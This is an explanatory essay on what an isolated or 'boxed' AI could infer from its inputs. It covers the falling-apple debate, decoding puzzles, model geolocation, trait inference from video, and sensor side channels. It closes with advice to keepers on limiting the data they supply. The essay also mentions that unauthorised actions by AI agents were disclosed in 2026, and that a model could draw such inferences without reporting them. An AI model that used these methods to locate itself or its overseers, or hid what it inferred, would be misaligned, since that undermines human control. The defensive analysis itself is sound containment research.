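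Solomonoff induction applies this procedure to every hypothesis that a program can express. No real machine can do that, so Yudkowsky uses it as the theoretical limit. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so picking out a 500-bit law takes roughly 500 bits of data. Yudkowsky has estimated that the laws of physics need only about 500 bits, according to a reader's comment on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), the best-known reply to his claim. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 7.4 million bits, almost 15,000 times as many.

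But few of those bits have anything to do with gravity. Yudkowsky grants that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find the law. A machine that had tested 10³⁰ programs a second since the Big Bang would have covered all the programs up to about 158 bits long, far short of 500. Any real mind would need shortcuts, and Yudkowsky argues that mathematics supplies them. For example, Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it.

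### What a webcam cannot see

In the 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal simplifies the problem by assuming that the AI can already read the image format. From two pictures in which the apple has turned slightly, the AI could then guess that the world has three dimensions, because marks near the middle of the apple would shift further than marks near its edge, and some would vanish on one side as others appeared on the other. With a third frame, it could also detect acceleration.

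After that, new frames add little because they are so much like the old ones. In a standard curve-fitting calculation, using 21 frames of the fall instead of 20 makes the estimate of the acceleration about 13% more precise. The extra frame adds less than a fifth of a bit of information about the acceleration, although it contains millions of bits.

The more serious difficulty is that the frames don't show masses attracting each other. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of

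F = G × m₁ × m₂/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

which titotal rounds to 2 × 10⁻¹². A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as hard. The post then gives an acceleration ten times too small, but correcting it hardly helps the AI. During a fall of half a second, each apple would move about three trillionths of a metre towards the other. The visual microphone measured movements some 30,000 times larger.

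Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help either, because wind isn't purely random. Two apples side by side could change the airflow in a way that pushes them together every time. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

Two apples falling side by side without approaching each other would look like evidence against Newton's law of gravitation to an observer who had never heard of the Earth. Explaining the fall by mutual attraction requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that objects carry some invisible property like electric charge. The frames also wouldn't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because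 its strength changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

Another of titotal's alternatives is that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. This is an odd example, since Einstein began developing general relativity from the idea that nobody in a closed room could tell gravity from acceleration. An AI that seriously considered the spaceship explanation would have made some progress towards his theory.

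The post's images are also a trick, because they are computer-generated. The apple comes from a rendered video and the grass from a graphics project, and neither program includes Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. An AI that confidently inferred either theory from these pictures would have been wrong about the code that drew them. Some readers replied that somebody in a world with real apples still decided to make the pictures. That is true, but to use that fact, the AI would have to reason about the people behind the images as well as the images themselves.

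### Whether relativity is the more complicated theory

Much of the discussion beneath the post concerns the assumption that Newton's theory is the natural default. Relativity predicts almost exactly the same force between everyday objects, so measuring that force can't favour either theory. The simplicity prior then decides, and a commenter argued that relativity might do about as well as Newton. Einstein's equations fit on one line:

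R_μν − ½R g_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy they contain. titotal objected that the symbols are shorthand for much longer expressions and that Newton's law takes far less code to simulate. The commenter replied that Newton's law looks short partly because people count the description of curved space but not that of flat space, and that a simplicity prior penalises the length of a law, not the time or effort needed to compute it. Physicists regard their theory of the strong nuclear force as elegant, although in many situations they can't calculate what it predicts.

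The two sides moved closer together. titotal accepted that relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, but three frames of an apple don't provide that knowledge. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

Another reader raised a problem that applies to both theories. The AI receives pixels, so a complete hypothesis has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the law of gravity. These extra descriptions, which the reader called bridge rules, take many more bits than the law does. Because the prior penalizes every extra bit equally, the best overall hypothesis might combine a strange law of physics with a simpler account of the camera. Someone answered that a few megabytes of pictures leave room for relativity, quantum theory and the bridge rules together. Even if they do, a wrong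 hypothesis could still score higher than the right one.

Several readers thought the light in the picture would reveal more than the apple's fall. Shadows show where the lamp or the sun is, drops of water on the apple bend light, and a lens bends each colour by a slightly different amount. One reader suggested that an AI could work from such effects to the laws of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. The camera limits this approach because it reduces the whole spectrum at each pixel to three numbers. A reader who had hoped to use the apple's spectrum agreed that the problem is substantially harder without a spectrograph.

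### Proposing a theory and confirming it

The disagreement depends partly on what it means to consider a hypothesis. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give relativity a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky made the much weaker claim that it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". If relativity takes ten more bits to describe than Newton's theory, it starts with about a thousandth of that theory's probability. An AI able to keep thousands of theories in mind could well include relativity.

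Confirming relativity from falling apples is close to impossible. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for a fall differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, while the three-frame measurement above has an error of 11%. On average, each such measurement provides about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits of evidence between the two theories. Collecting ten bits at one measurement a second would take more than five billion years. Even this assumes the AI knows exactly how strong gravity should be at that spot. If it doesn't, a slightly heavier planet would explain the difference just as well.

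Astronomers found better evidence in places where Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree by a measurable amount. Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree. One of titotal's readers pointed out that Einstein trusted his theory before anyone had measured the starlight. But Einstein had two centuries of physics to build on.

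The weaker claim is therefore plausible for a mind with enough mathematics and time, but the stronger one is wrong. An untested idea can still be useful. An AI that had already thought of relativity would know what to measure to test it if a later picture happened to include the right part of the sky.

### A file solved in two days

People can test how well they decode unfamiliar data, even though nobody can run the apple experiment on a superintelligence. In June 2022, a member of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, posted a small binary file with a story about a friend at NASA who couldn't identify it. Participants could work together and had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, ideally as a short program, but they needed only two days.

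The file held 2,095 numbers. The generating program starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and works along the list. If either of the next two numbers, x and y, is larger than 2 in size, it adds x/2 to the end and moves forward one place. Otherwise, it adds three numbers,

xy + 1, x − y and y − x,

and moves forward two places. The list therefore continues with 0.65 and 1.05, which are halves of 1.3 and 2.1. The next pair is −0.5 and 0.65, and this gives 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

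One participant tried reading every eight bytes of the file as a floating-point number, the standard way computers store decimals. All the values were between about −4 and 4.2, which would be very unlikely if the guess were wrong. Others noticed that pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15 appeared repeatedly and that some numbers were half of earlier ones. The winner worked out the rest and wrote a program that reproduced the file exactly.

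This was impressive, but the participants had a lot of help. They knew that a short program existed, and the numbers were in a format familiar to every programmer. The file also recorded every step of the process, whereas a camera pointed at a room captures only a small, noisy part of what happens there. The organiser later accepted that the puzzle had been too easy, but still counted the result in favour of intelligence. The alien backstory had made the puzzle harder, though, because it led some people to dismiss the ordinary number format.

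### A photograph in disguise

*Eavesdropping on aliens*, another LessWrong puzzle, was closer to the webcam example. Its author had argued that unknown binary files are much harder to decode than Yudkowsky's supporters think, and built one that imitated data from an alien sensor. The file held a 1,000 by 600 pixel image, with a single colour measured at each pixel, as in a real camera. The author stored each pixel as a 24-bit number, added noise, split the number into four groups of six bits and gave each group a seventh bit for detecting errors.

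A solver extracted a recognisable picture from the disguised file almost at once by reading it in groups of seven bits, keeping every fourth group and arranging the results as a greyscale image. The picture showed a piece of crystallised bismuth, a metal that forms colourful stepped shapes. The author had expected people to decipher the transmission format before they saw anything. But neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to be alike, so even a partly wrong reading can produce a visible image.

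The solver then recovered the colour pattern, the error-detecting bits and the exact formula for the noise. The file also contained traces of JPEG compression that its author hadn't meant to leave. They showed that the supposed alien data had started out as an ordinary picture file, and a reverse image search turned up the stock photograph. For a boxed AI, such leftovers may matter more than the laws of physics, because they reveal something about the people who prepared the data.

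The puzzle also tested the idea that the shortest description of a picture is a model of the scene. Before it was posted, one participant in the debate predicted that the best compression would come from simulating the objects and their lighting, then adding a list of corrections. The solver's best result was about 712,000 bytes, of which random noise took up at least 465,000. A general-purpose compression program, given the data in a sensible order, came within about 800 bytes of that size. Neither compressed version contained a model of the crystal. The solver thought a three-dimensional model might become worthwhile with dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles, but not with one.

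### A short program that is hard to find

After the first contest, its organiser posted a harder file in *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. The program that generated the file was about as short as the solution to the earlier puzzle and used only whole-number arithmetic, basic logic and lists. But it took almost ten minutes to run, and the organiser expected nobody to find it. The discussion beneath the post contains no solution.

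A single unsolved puzzle is weak evidence, especially since many people had just used up their enthusiasm on the previous one. It does illustrate a gap in the argument from simplicity, which is that a short law can still be very hard to work out from its results. Someone who rewrote the program to run 100 times faster, as the organiser suggested, would still need about six seconds to test each guess, so a million guesses would take ten weeks. Encryption is an extreme case, since a short program can produce output that nobody without the key can tell from random noise.

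Physics may be easier to work out than this, because many of its laws leave regular traces that an observer can study one at a time. A reader of the *Challenge* post advised puzzle designers to imitate that by putting a recognisable pattern into every layer of a message. Without one, solvers can't tell whether they are getting closer.

### A message from Mars

The largest of these tests was an art project by Daniela de Paulis, an artist in residence at the SETI Institute, which searches for life beyond Earth. On 24 May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that she and a small team had designed to resemble one from aliens. Several radio telescopes picked it up, and the organisers published the 18.3 gigabytes of raw recordings as *A Sign in Space*.

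An online community of about 5,000 people extracted the message from the radio signal in ten days, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). The SETI Institute had earlier reported that it took a week and credited enthusiasts who process radio signals in software. Participants had to separate the message from the spacecraft's other data, but they knew which spacecraft had sent it and how such transmissions generally work. The signal was also unusually strong because it came from a nearby planet. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026), which reviews a large search for alien signals, treats the project as a test of detection and follow-up.

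The result was a black picture with scattered white dots, which the community called the "starmap". People shared hundreds of interpretations, including braille and Morse code, and the designers neither confirmed nor denied any of them. Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli produced a correct solution on 7 June 2024, more than a year after the transmission.

The picture turned out to be the starting position of a cellular automaton, the kind of explanation that is rejected in Yudkowsky's story. In the method published by the SETI Institute (2024), the automaton divides the picture into blocks of two by two pixels. If a block contains exactly one white pixel, that pixel moves anticlockwise to the next corner, while other blocks stay unchanged. The block grid then shifts by one pixel, and the rule runs again. After 6,625 rounds, the 625 white pixels form diagrams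 of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. This arrangement lasts only one round, so checking only every hundredth round would have missed it.

Nicioli reports in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* that Ken Chaffin had decades of amateur experience with cellular automata and suspected one as soon as he saw the starmap. He recognised the amino acids from chemistry lessons at school. The message also began with a header indicating which blocks to rotate. Even with these advantages, the Chaffins spent thousands of hours on it.

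Nobody has established what the amino acids are supposed to mean, and ESA describes the interpretation as open, as with any work of art. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes an earlier experiment with a clearer standard of success, in which people had to answer six questions to show that they had understood a made-up alien message.

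### What the solvers already knew

| Test | What the data contained | Outcome | What solvers knew or recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LessWrong contest | 2,095 numbers from a short program | Solved in two days | Standard number format; a short program existed |
| *Eavesdropping on aliens* | A disguised photograph with added noise | Picture seen almost at once, format then decoded | How cameras store colour; what bismuth looks like |
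| *Challenge* | Output of a slow but short program | No solution in the discussion | Kinds of operation used; length of the program |
| *A Sign in Space*, extraction | A picture within a spacecraft's radio signal | 7–10 days | The spacecraft and its way of transmitting |
| *A Sign in Space*, decoding | An automaton that forms five molecules | More than a year | Cellular automata; school chemistry |

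The solvers did best when the data resembled something familiar, such as a common number format, a photograph or a spacecraft's signal. When they had to think of an unfamiliar process, they took a year or found nothing. The solvers were all people working in their spare time, so their results don't limit what a faster and more patient mind could do. However, the puzzles were designed, mostly by people who wanted them solved, whereas nobody designs a falling apple to carry a message. The keepers of a boxed AI would probably still give it the pictures in a plain format.

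None of these tests asked anyone to discover an unknown law of nature. Such a test is hard to run fairly, because people can't forget the physics they know, and an AI trained on human writing has already learned physics from it. One of titotal's readers asked GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to play a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. It proposed a universal force that draws objects towards the centre of the Earth. No frame of a falling apple shows the Earth's centre, and GPT-4 had no video, only the request. Its theory of gravity came from its training data, which also contained general relativity.

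## What an isolated AI could learn from the sensors it has

A real boxed AI would have read much of what people have written, so it would need much less information from its sensors than the imagined watcher of the falling apple, which starts with no knowledge of the world. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so picking out one of them takes about 27 bits. But if the AI knew from its training which company built it, and that the company runs its computers at eight sites, it would need only three bits to pick out the right site. A mains hum at 60 Hz instead of 50 Hz might rule out half of the sites.

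The AI would also have read published methods for recovering sound from video and a pulse from footage of a face, so it wouldn't have to invent them. It would still need a recording that contains the signal and some way to run calculations on it.

### What each input could reveal

In the table below, "demonstrated" means that someone has recovered the information from this kind of data, usually with software written for the purpose. It doesn't mean an AI system did so on its own initiative.

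| Input | Demonstrated | Plausible | Unsupported | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | Rough location; some personal traits | Time of day from shadows; type of camera | Words spoken in the room | Cropping; removing file data; lower resolution |
| Video | Pulse; date from lamp flicker, given a log; some sound from a nearby loudspeaker | Breathing rate; daily routines | Ordinary conversation from compressed footage | Fewer frames; no faces |
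| Audio | Words; speakers; often the country; date from mains hum, given a log | Nearby machines from their noise | A street address from background noise alone | A transcript instead of sound |
| Motion readings | Speech from the same phone's loudspeaker; the wearer's activity | Footsteps or machinery nearby | Words of someone talking nearby | Filtering, then a few readings a second |
| Position readings | Location, directly | Home, workplace and habits | Conversation | Distance from a chosen point instead of coordinates |
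| Temperature readings | Nothing in these cases | Day and night; heating times; a computer's workload | Speech | A rounded reading every few minutes |
| Voltage readings | The grid, from fast readings at a socket | A computer's workload; speech from a loudspeaker on the same supply | Speech from one reading a minute | A signal that says only whether the voltage is in range |

Thermometers respond too slowly to register speech. One with a time constant of ten seconds weakens a 100 Hz fluctuation by a factor of more than 6,000. The same thermometer could follow the sun warming a room, and one inside a computer would show when the machine was under heavy load.

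The information in a voltmeter's readings depends on where it is connected and how often it takes them. A few hundred readings a second from a power socket give the grid's frequency more cleanly than any microphone. If the voltmeter is on a supply line shared with a loudspeaker, fast readings would probably contain the speech being played, much like the speech Nassi and colleagues recovered from indicator lights.

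### Locating photographs

The closest test to an isolated AI looking at pictures is in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken without search, tools or the location data stored in the files. Anthropic compared their results with published ones from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street-level pictures.

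| Model or players | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 23.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 | 23.1 |
| GeoGuessr's top division | 151 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 385 | 16.7 |
| GeoGuessr's Gold division | 1,714 | Not reported |

The human players' figures are only a rough guide, because the players saw different pictures and could look around. Models might also have seen some of the Flickr photographs in training, but Anthropic reports similar results on pictures from after the models' training data ended. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, while two weaker models were misled by a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand.

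Models did worse in other tests. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, only 14 of 280 answers correctly gave a photograph's location, date and photographer. This standard is much stricter, since a photograph seldom contains any clue to who took it. Newer models aren't always better. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a test in which the investigative group Bellingcat showed models a picture of a Dutch beach and a Ferris wheel. Many chose the wrong Dutch resort, two versions of GPT-5 chose France, and only Google's AI Mode named the right town. Still, Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins had found in April 2025 that models had "improved dramatically" since 2023 at locating and dating images (quoted in Willison, 2025).

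The ability to locate pictures seems to come with general training. James Hays, a computer scientist who built a test set with a GeoGuessr world champion, told Georgia Tech (2026) that models do it surprisingly well without being trained to. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that works in several steps using tools, which more than halved the share of pictures it answered with "unknown". A boxed AI couldn't use any tool that needs the internet.

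A strong model should therefore get the region right from many outdoor photographs, and the exact spot from a minority. Indoor pictures usually contain fewer clues, though a wall socket, a label or a view through a window could each narrow down the country. Anthropic had removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, so the scores don't apply to a photograph of a bare wall.

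### Personal traits from pictures

For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and asked seven models to infer seven things about the person who made each video, including age, occupation and income. Sixty volunteers did the same for a sample of the videos. The paper calls the models' ability "superhuman". The models' best score for occupation was 76.9%, compared with 29.9% for the volunteers.

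That score counts only the questions a model chose to answer. The model that earned it declined to answer 96.5% of the time, so it named the right occupation for fewer than 3% of the videos. A less cautious model, qwen-vl-max, gives a fairer comparison. It answered about three quarters of the occupation questions and got 35.1% of those right. That is 26.5% of all the videos, slightly below the volunteers' score. By the same calculation, it did worse than the volunteers on age (40% against 56%) and better on location (28% against 21%). The instructions allowed "unknown" as an answer, so forcing it to guess would have raised its totals somewhat. The evidence supports the claim that these models, all of which are now old, guess about as well as people, but not that they guess better.

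Some traits are much easier to infer than others. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on invented social media profiles. Adding pictures to the text raised the average score for inferring a person's sex from 18.5 to 92.9, but no model scored above 6 on income. Clues that reveal little in one picture can also add up. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites several studies in which combining pictures produced increasingly detailed profiles. A boxed AI with a fixed camera could accumulate clues in this way because it would see the same people every day.

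### Locating a sound

A microphone built to record speech also picks up clues to its location. *The Sonar Moment* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on locating 1,444 sound recordings from 72 countries and territories. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, named the right country for 51% of the recordings and placed 19% within 10 kilometres of their true location. Its average error was 1,548 kilometres when the recording contained speech and 3,727 kilometres when it did not. Language and accent were evidently the main clues, though birdsong, trains and waves also helped.

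These figures are too high for ordinary recordings, because the clips were chosen from a larger collection in a way that favoured kinds of sound an earlier Gemini model had successfully used to find a location. An ordinary recording may contain only sounds like rain on a roof, which are much the same everywhere.

A transcript leaves out accents, birdsong and mains hum, but what people say and how they phrase it can still reveal where they are. In another of Anthropic's tests, models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users and estimated where they lived. At least one model placed 135 of them within a kilometre of home. Most of these users had named a street, a campus building or a venue, but 17 had given only indirect clues such as slang, sports teams and local television. The models could search the web, so an isolated AI would probably do worse.

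### Models and raw sensor data

Current models reason well about a description of what happened but poorly about thousands of raw numbers. *BALMS* (2026), a test of inferring mental health from phone and smartwatch data, found this pattern. The predictions were often no worse with the watch data alone.

Models interpret sensor readings much more accurately when they can write programs to analyze them. In *SensingAgents* (2026), a single model given raw motion-sensor readings identified the wearer's activity 30.2% of the time. A group of cooperating models that wrote their own analysis programs reached 61.3%, although some of the programs contained endless loops or faulty statistics. With analysis tools designed by people, accuracy rose to 79.5%.

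AI models also do well on some tasks and badly on others when they analyse radio recordings. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMRB*, gave 14 models files of raw radio samples and let them analyse the files with Python code. The 200 problems used simulated signals, and conventional programs could recover every correct answer to within 1%, so any failure was due to the model. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 78.9%. On average, the models scored 84.9% on basic measurements, such as a signal's frequency and strength, but only 21.2% when they had to combine many measurements to design a system.

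The easier problems came with a summary of how many signals there were and roughly where to find them. The harder ones did not, and missing a signal at the start spoiled every later step. An isolated AI looking for an unknown trace would face the harder kind of problem. But adding a final check of the answers and a simple fixed program that marked the occupied frequencies raised scores by 4 to 18 points, so part of the difficulty is knowing where to begin.

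These results make the ability to run programs almost as important as the sensor. A model that receives video only as pictures can't measure a shift of a hundredth of a pixel, but one that can open the file and run code could, in principle, apply the phase method of Davis and colleagues to it. Measuring a pulse takes a simpler calculation. Li and Li (2026), in *Non-contact, Real-time, Heart-rate Measurement using Image Processing with Commodity Cameras*, did it with an ordinary laptop camera, and all ten of their readings came within three beats a minute of an Apple Watch. Ten readings are very little evidence of accuracy, but they show that the equipment can be basic.

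### AI systems that look for side channels

Researchers have already used AI to find new leaks. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SCAgent, a system that searches for ways an iPhone app could learn what the user is doing elsewhere on the phone. A language model processes Apple's documentation and proposes readings that might leak information, such as memory or network use. Because such models sometimes propose readings that don't exist, the system checks each idea against the documentation and tests it on a phone.

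SCAgent found 39 previously unreported ways of measuring activity. Using all its channels together, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy. When Xu and colleagues excluded the channels known from earlier research, its accuracy was still 95.0%. A list of known leaks is therefore a poor guide to what machine readings can reveal.

However, the system had to learn what each app looked like from labeled recordings made while that app was open. A boxed AI that receives only sensor readings has no such labels unless another input supplies them. A camera could do so by showing who entered the room each time the temperature rose, so two harmless-looking inputs may reveal more together than either does alone.

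SCAgent uses readings that software makes available, and Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude power use, radio emissions and other physical side channels. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits AgentSCA, a 2023 system that was also built for the task, with the first use of a language-model agent on physical side channels.

None of the studies described here documents an AI system using a physical side channel without being asked. The evolved radio is the nearest precedent, but it came from a blind search over circuits, not from a system that understood what it was receiving. The absence of cases is only weak evidence that AI systems don't do this, because few tests look for it and a model that made such an inference without reporting it would leave no trace outside itself. The unauthorised actions by AI agents disclosed in 2026, including those in Anthropic's *Investigating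 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), took place over computer networks.

### One camera in a lit room

Suppose an isolated AI has to report whether a meeting room is in use. Its operators install a fixed camera that records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames a second and covers a strip of the room four metres wide. The room has a window and is lit by mains-powered lamps. A loudspeaker stands on the same shelf as the camera.

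At one byte per pixel, the camera produces 62 million bytes of raw frames a second. From these the AI can see faces, clothes, screens and whatever is outside the window. It might also detect the pulse of someone sitting still, although a face 15 centimetres wide is only about 70 pixels across. If the lamps flicker, the rows of each frame record the flicker, and the AI could date the video by comparing it with a log of the grid's frequency.

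A bag of chips on the table would be no use as a microphone. The camera has about half a pixel per millimetre, compared with 17.8 in the 2014 test of the scaling rule, so the bag's image moves a thirty-seventh as far. The whole bag also covers about 14,000 pixels instead of 192,000. By Davis and colleagues' rule, these two differences lower the signal-to-noise ratio by about 43 dB, and the slower camera would lower it further. The loudspeaker on the shelf is a more serious concern because it can shake the lens directly, as in the *Side Eye* experiments.

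Compressed video at one frame a second has a Nyquist limit of 0.5 Hz. A pulse of 72 beats a minute (1.2 Hz) appears at 0.2 Hz, as do pulses of 48, 108, 132 and 168, so the video can't distinguish between them. Compression has probably also erased the change in skin colour caused by the pulse. Breathing at 15 breaths a minute (0.25 Hz) is below the limit and may still be visible in the movement of someone's shoulders.

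Speech from the loudspeaker can't be recovered. If the sensor reads its rows as fast as the Pixel 2 did, each frame covers 32 milliseconds, so 97% of the sound is missing. Lamp flicker might be easier to recover. On a 50 Hz grid, its light and dark bands would stay in place from one frame to the next if the grid frequency were exactly 50 Hz, and drift slowly if it were not. An examiner needs that drift pattern, but nobody seems to have tested whether it is still detectable after this much compression.

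Most of what people can see in a room is still there when video is reduced to single frames. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, one model's accuracy on location was about 31% with either full videos or single frames, counting only the questions it answered. Its accuracy on age fell from 54% with full videos to 47% with single frames.

Even at a lower frame rate, a camera also records the daily change in daylight. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so an AI with an accurate clock could estimate its longitude from the midpoint between dawn and dusk. An error of ten minutes in that midpoint would put the estimate about 170 kilometres off at the latitude of London. Closing the blinds prevents the AI from making this estimate.

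Software outside the box now looks at the pictures and sends **a text description**, such as "Two people are at the table, one is typing, and it is getting dark outside." That is about 80 characters, or at most 640 bits. The description leaves out the pulse, the flicker and the sound, but it still includes the dusk and any place names the software reads from a poster. Its vocabulary can also hint at the location, since "crisps" points to Britain.

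| Information | Raw frames | One frame a second | Text description |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and activities | Yes | Mostly | If mentioned |
| Signs and objects | Yes | If large enough | If mentioned |
| Times of dawn and dusk | Yes | Yes | If mentioned |
| Pulse | Plausible | Very unlikely | No |
| Lamp flicker | Yes, if the lamps flicker | Untested | No |
| Speech from the loudspeaker | A few expected words | No | No |

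The original task needs less data than any of these. Reporting "in use" or "empty" takes one bit, so a report every five minutes gives the AI 288 bits a day. Even this much data reveals working hours and weekends, from which the AI might guess a time zone.

### Supplying only what the task needs

Keepers should judge an input by everything it carries, not by its label. Data from a "room camera" may include a clock, a location and information about several people's health. The useful questions are how often the sensor takes readings, how detailed they are, what else shares its power supply or shelf, what the file records about the equipment, and how long the AI will receive the data.

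The reduction has to happen before the data reach the AI. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for programmers, says that Gemini models by default receive one frame for each second of video. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens per frame in one configuration, a token being the unit in which a model takes its input. This coarse sampling is not reliable protection, because it is only a setting. In a newer mode that Google offers, the model chooses which parts of a video to inspect and at what frame rate and resolution. If the full file is inside the box, the detail that coarse sampling leaves out is there too.

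The defences that Xu and colleagues list for phones also suit an isolated AI: switching off a reading, updating it less often, rounding it or adding noise. An AI that can average over months of readings may find a steady pattern despite rounding and noise, so updating less often is usually the better choice, provided the signal is filtered first.

A machine that controls a greenhouse fan needs far less data than a thermometer can supply. If the thermometer sends a 16-bit number 100 times a second, the machine receives 1,600 bits a second. One reading every five minutes, in half-degree steps, would be enough to control the fan without harming the plants. Each reading would take six bits to cover a range of 32 degrees, so the machine would receive 1/80,000 as much data.

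Pictures are harder to reduce, because the part that reveals the location may also be the part the task needs. Cropping works when the two are separate. *GeoCloak* (2026) proposes altering the clues at the edges of a photograph to hide its location while preserving its meaning. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* describes an older system called Life-Tags, which stored labels for what a camera captured instead of the images.

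The people isolating an AI can test any of these measures by giving the reduced data to another capable model that can run programs and asking it who recorded the data, where and when. A correct answer shows that the data still reveal too much, but a wrong answer is less conclusive because the isolated AI may be more capable than the one tested.
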